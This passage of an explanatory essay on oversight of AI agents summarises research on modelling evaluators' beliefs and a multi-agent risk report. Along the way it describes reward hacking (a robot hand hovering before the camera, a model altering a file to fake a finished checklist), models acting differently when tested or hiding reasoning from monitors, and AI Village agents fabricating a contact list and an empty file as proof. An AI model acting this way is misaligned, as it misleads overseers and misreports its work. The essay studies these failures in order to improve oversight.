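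Training can reward whatever looks good to an evaluator, so an agent can mislead observers without planning to deceive them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several examples. In one, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who watched the video rewarded it as if it had grasped the ball. In another, a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. A third study found that models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overestimating the quality of answers and computer programs. These cases show that bad behaviour can make a good impression, but not how often a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

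To detect that, the certifier needs evidence from outside the tests. She can make tests look like ordinary work and compare the results with records from actual use. If the agent is a language model, she can also read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls such reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. The report also warns that the reasoning may not match the strategy the model follows, and that penalising a model for what monitors find could teach it to hide the evidence. It recommends keeping the monitors' scores out of training.

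### When people and agents count different things

The evaluators of the robot hand knew what they wanted, but they were wrong about what they had seen. Lang and Forré propose to correct for this by modelling what a person believes an agent has done. They describe each run by how strongly certain features are present, and assume that the person's rating is

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × how much she values it)

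Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 points and hovering at 0. The hand is hovering, but the video leads her to believe the grasp is 90% complete, so she gives it 9 points. A learner that attributes her rating to what actually happened infers that hovering is worth 9 points, while one that accounts for her belief divides 9 by 0.9 and correctly infers that a grasp is worth 10.

Some ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows her beliefs exactly. If she always believes that the hand has lifted the ball whenever it has grasped it, the learner can infer only the combined value of grasping and lifting from her ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The same requirement applies to demonstrations, but for ratings the features have to vary separately in the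 person's mind as well as in the environment.

Lang and Forré also show that an exact model isn't necessary, which matters because nobody can list all the features a person uses. A richer set of features is enough if a linear formula can translate it into the person's own features in a way that fits that person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to supply such a set, because these models may already represent most of the concepts people use. Their proposal is theoretical, with no experiments on people, and an AI model's representations could lack a concept that an evaluator relies on.

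Lang and Forré want machines to understand people, but a teacher could also use their idea to help people understand machines. For example, a pedestrian might think a delivery robot is avoiding a puddle when it is really avoiding a weak mobile signal. A teacher who modelled only the robot would consider this demonstration informative. A teacher who also modelled what the pedestrian had noticed would next show the robot on a dry street with a weak signal, and then on a wet street with a strong one. The teacher would still have to tell the pedestrian that signals matter, because she can't see them.

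### Many agents with shared conventions

When agents work together, an observer may understand each message and still not know why the group acts as it does. Reid and colleagues describe how agents can gradually change what a term or task means as they adapt to one another. Each agent checks its work against what the others have given it, and nothing keeps the shared meaning consistent with the facts or with what the people in charge intended.

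One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Each agent wasted more than eight hours.

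These agents' search makes more sense as the result of a false belief, but an observer who inferred their priorities from their actions might conclude that they valued the contacts very highly. To interpret the search correctly, she would have to know about the empty file and how the agents had come to trust it, and no single agent's record contained all of that information.

People could read every message in this case. Reid and colleagues also worry that agents' communication might become unreadable, either through gradual drift or because monitoring encourages hidden codes. The AI Village example is only loose evidence of such drift, since the agents drifted away from the facts while still writing ordinary English.

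Several of the report's proposed controls would make a group of agents easier to follow. Agents could hand over work in a standard form that states the task, the sender and the purpose in plain language. The system could record who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. It could also paraphrase messages before passing them on, which blocks many, but not all, hidden signals.

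Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the people who oversee the agents. Reviewers would use the records of finished jobs to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation would measure how accurate they were, how long they took and which handovers they missed. As with the route-tracing tests for a single robot, the reviewers' scores would be better evidence of understanding than their confidence.
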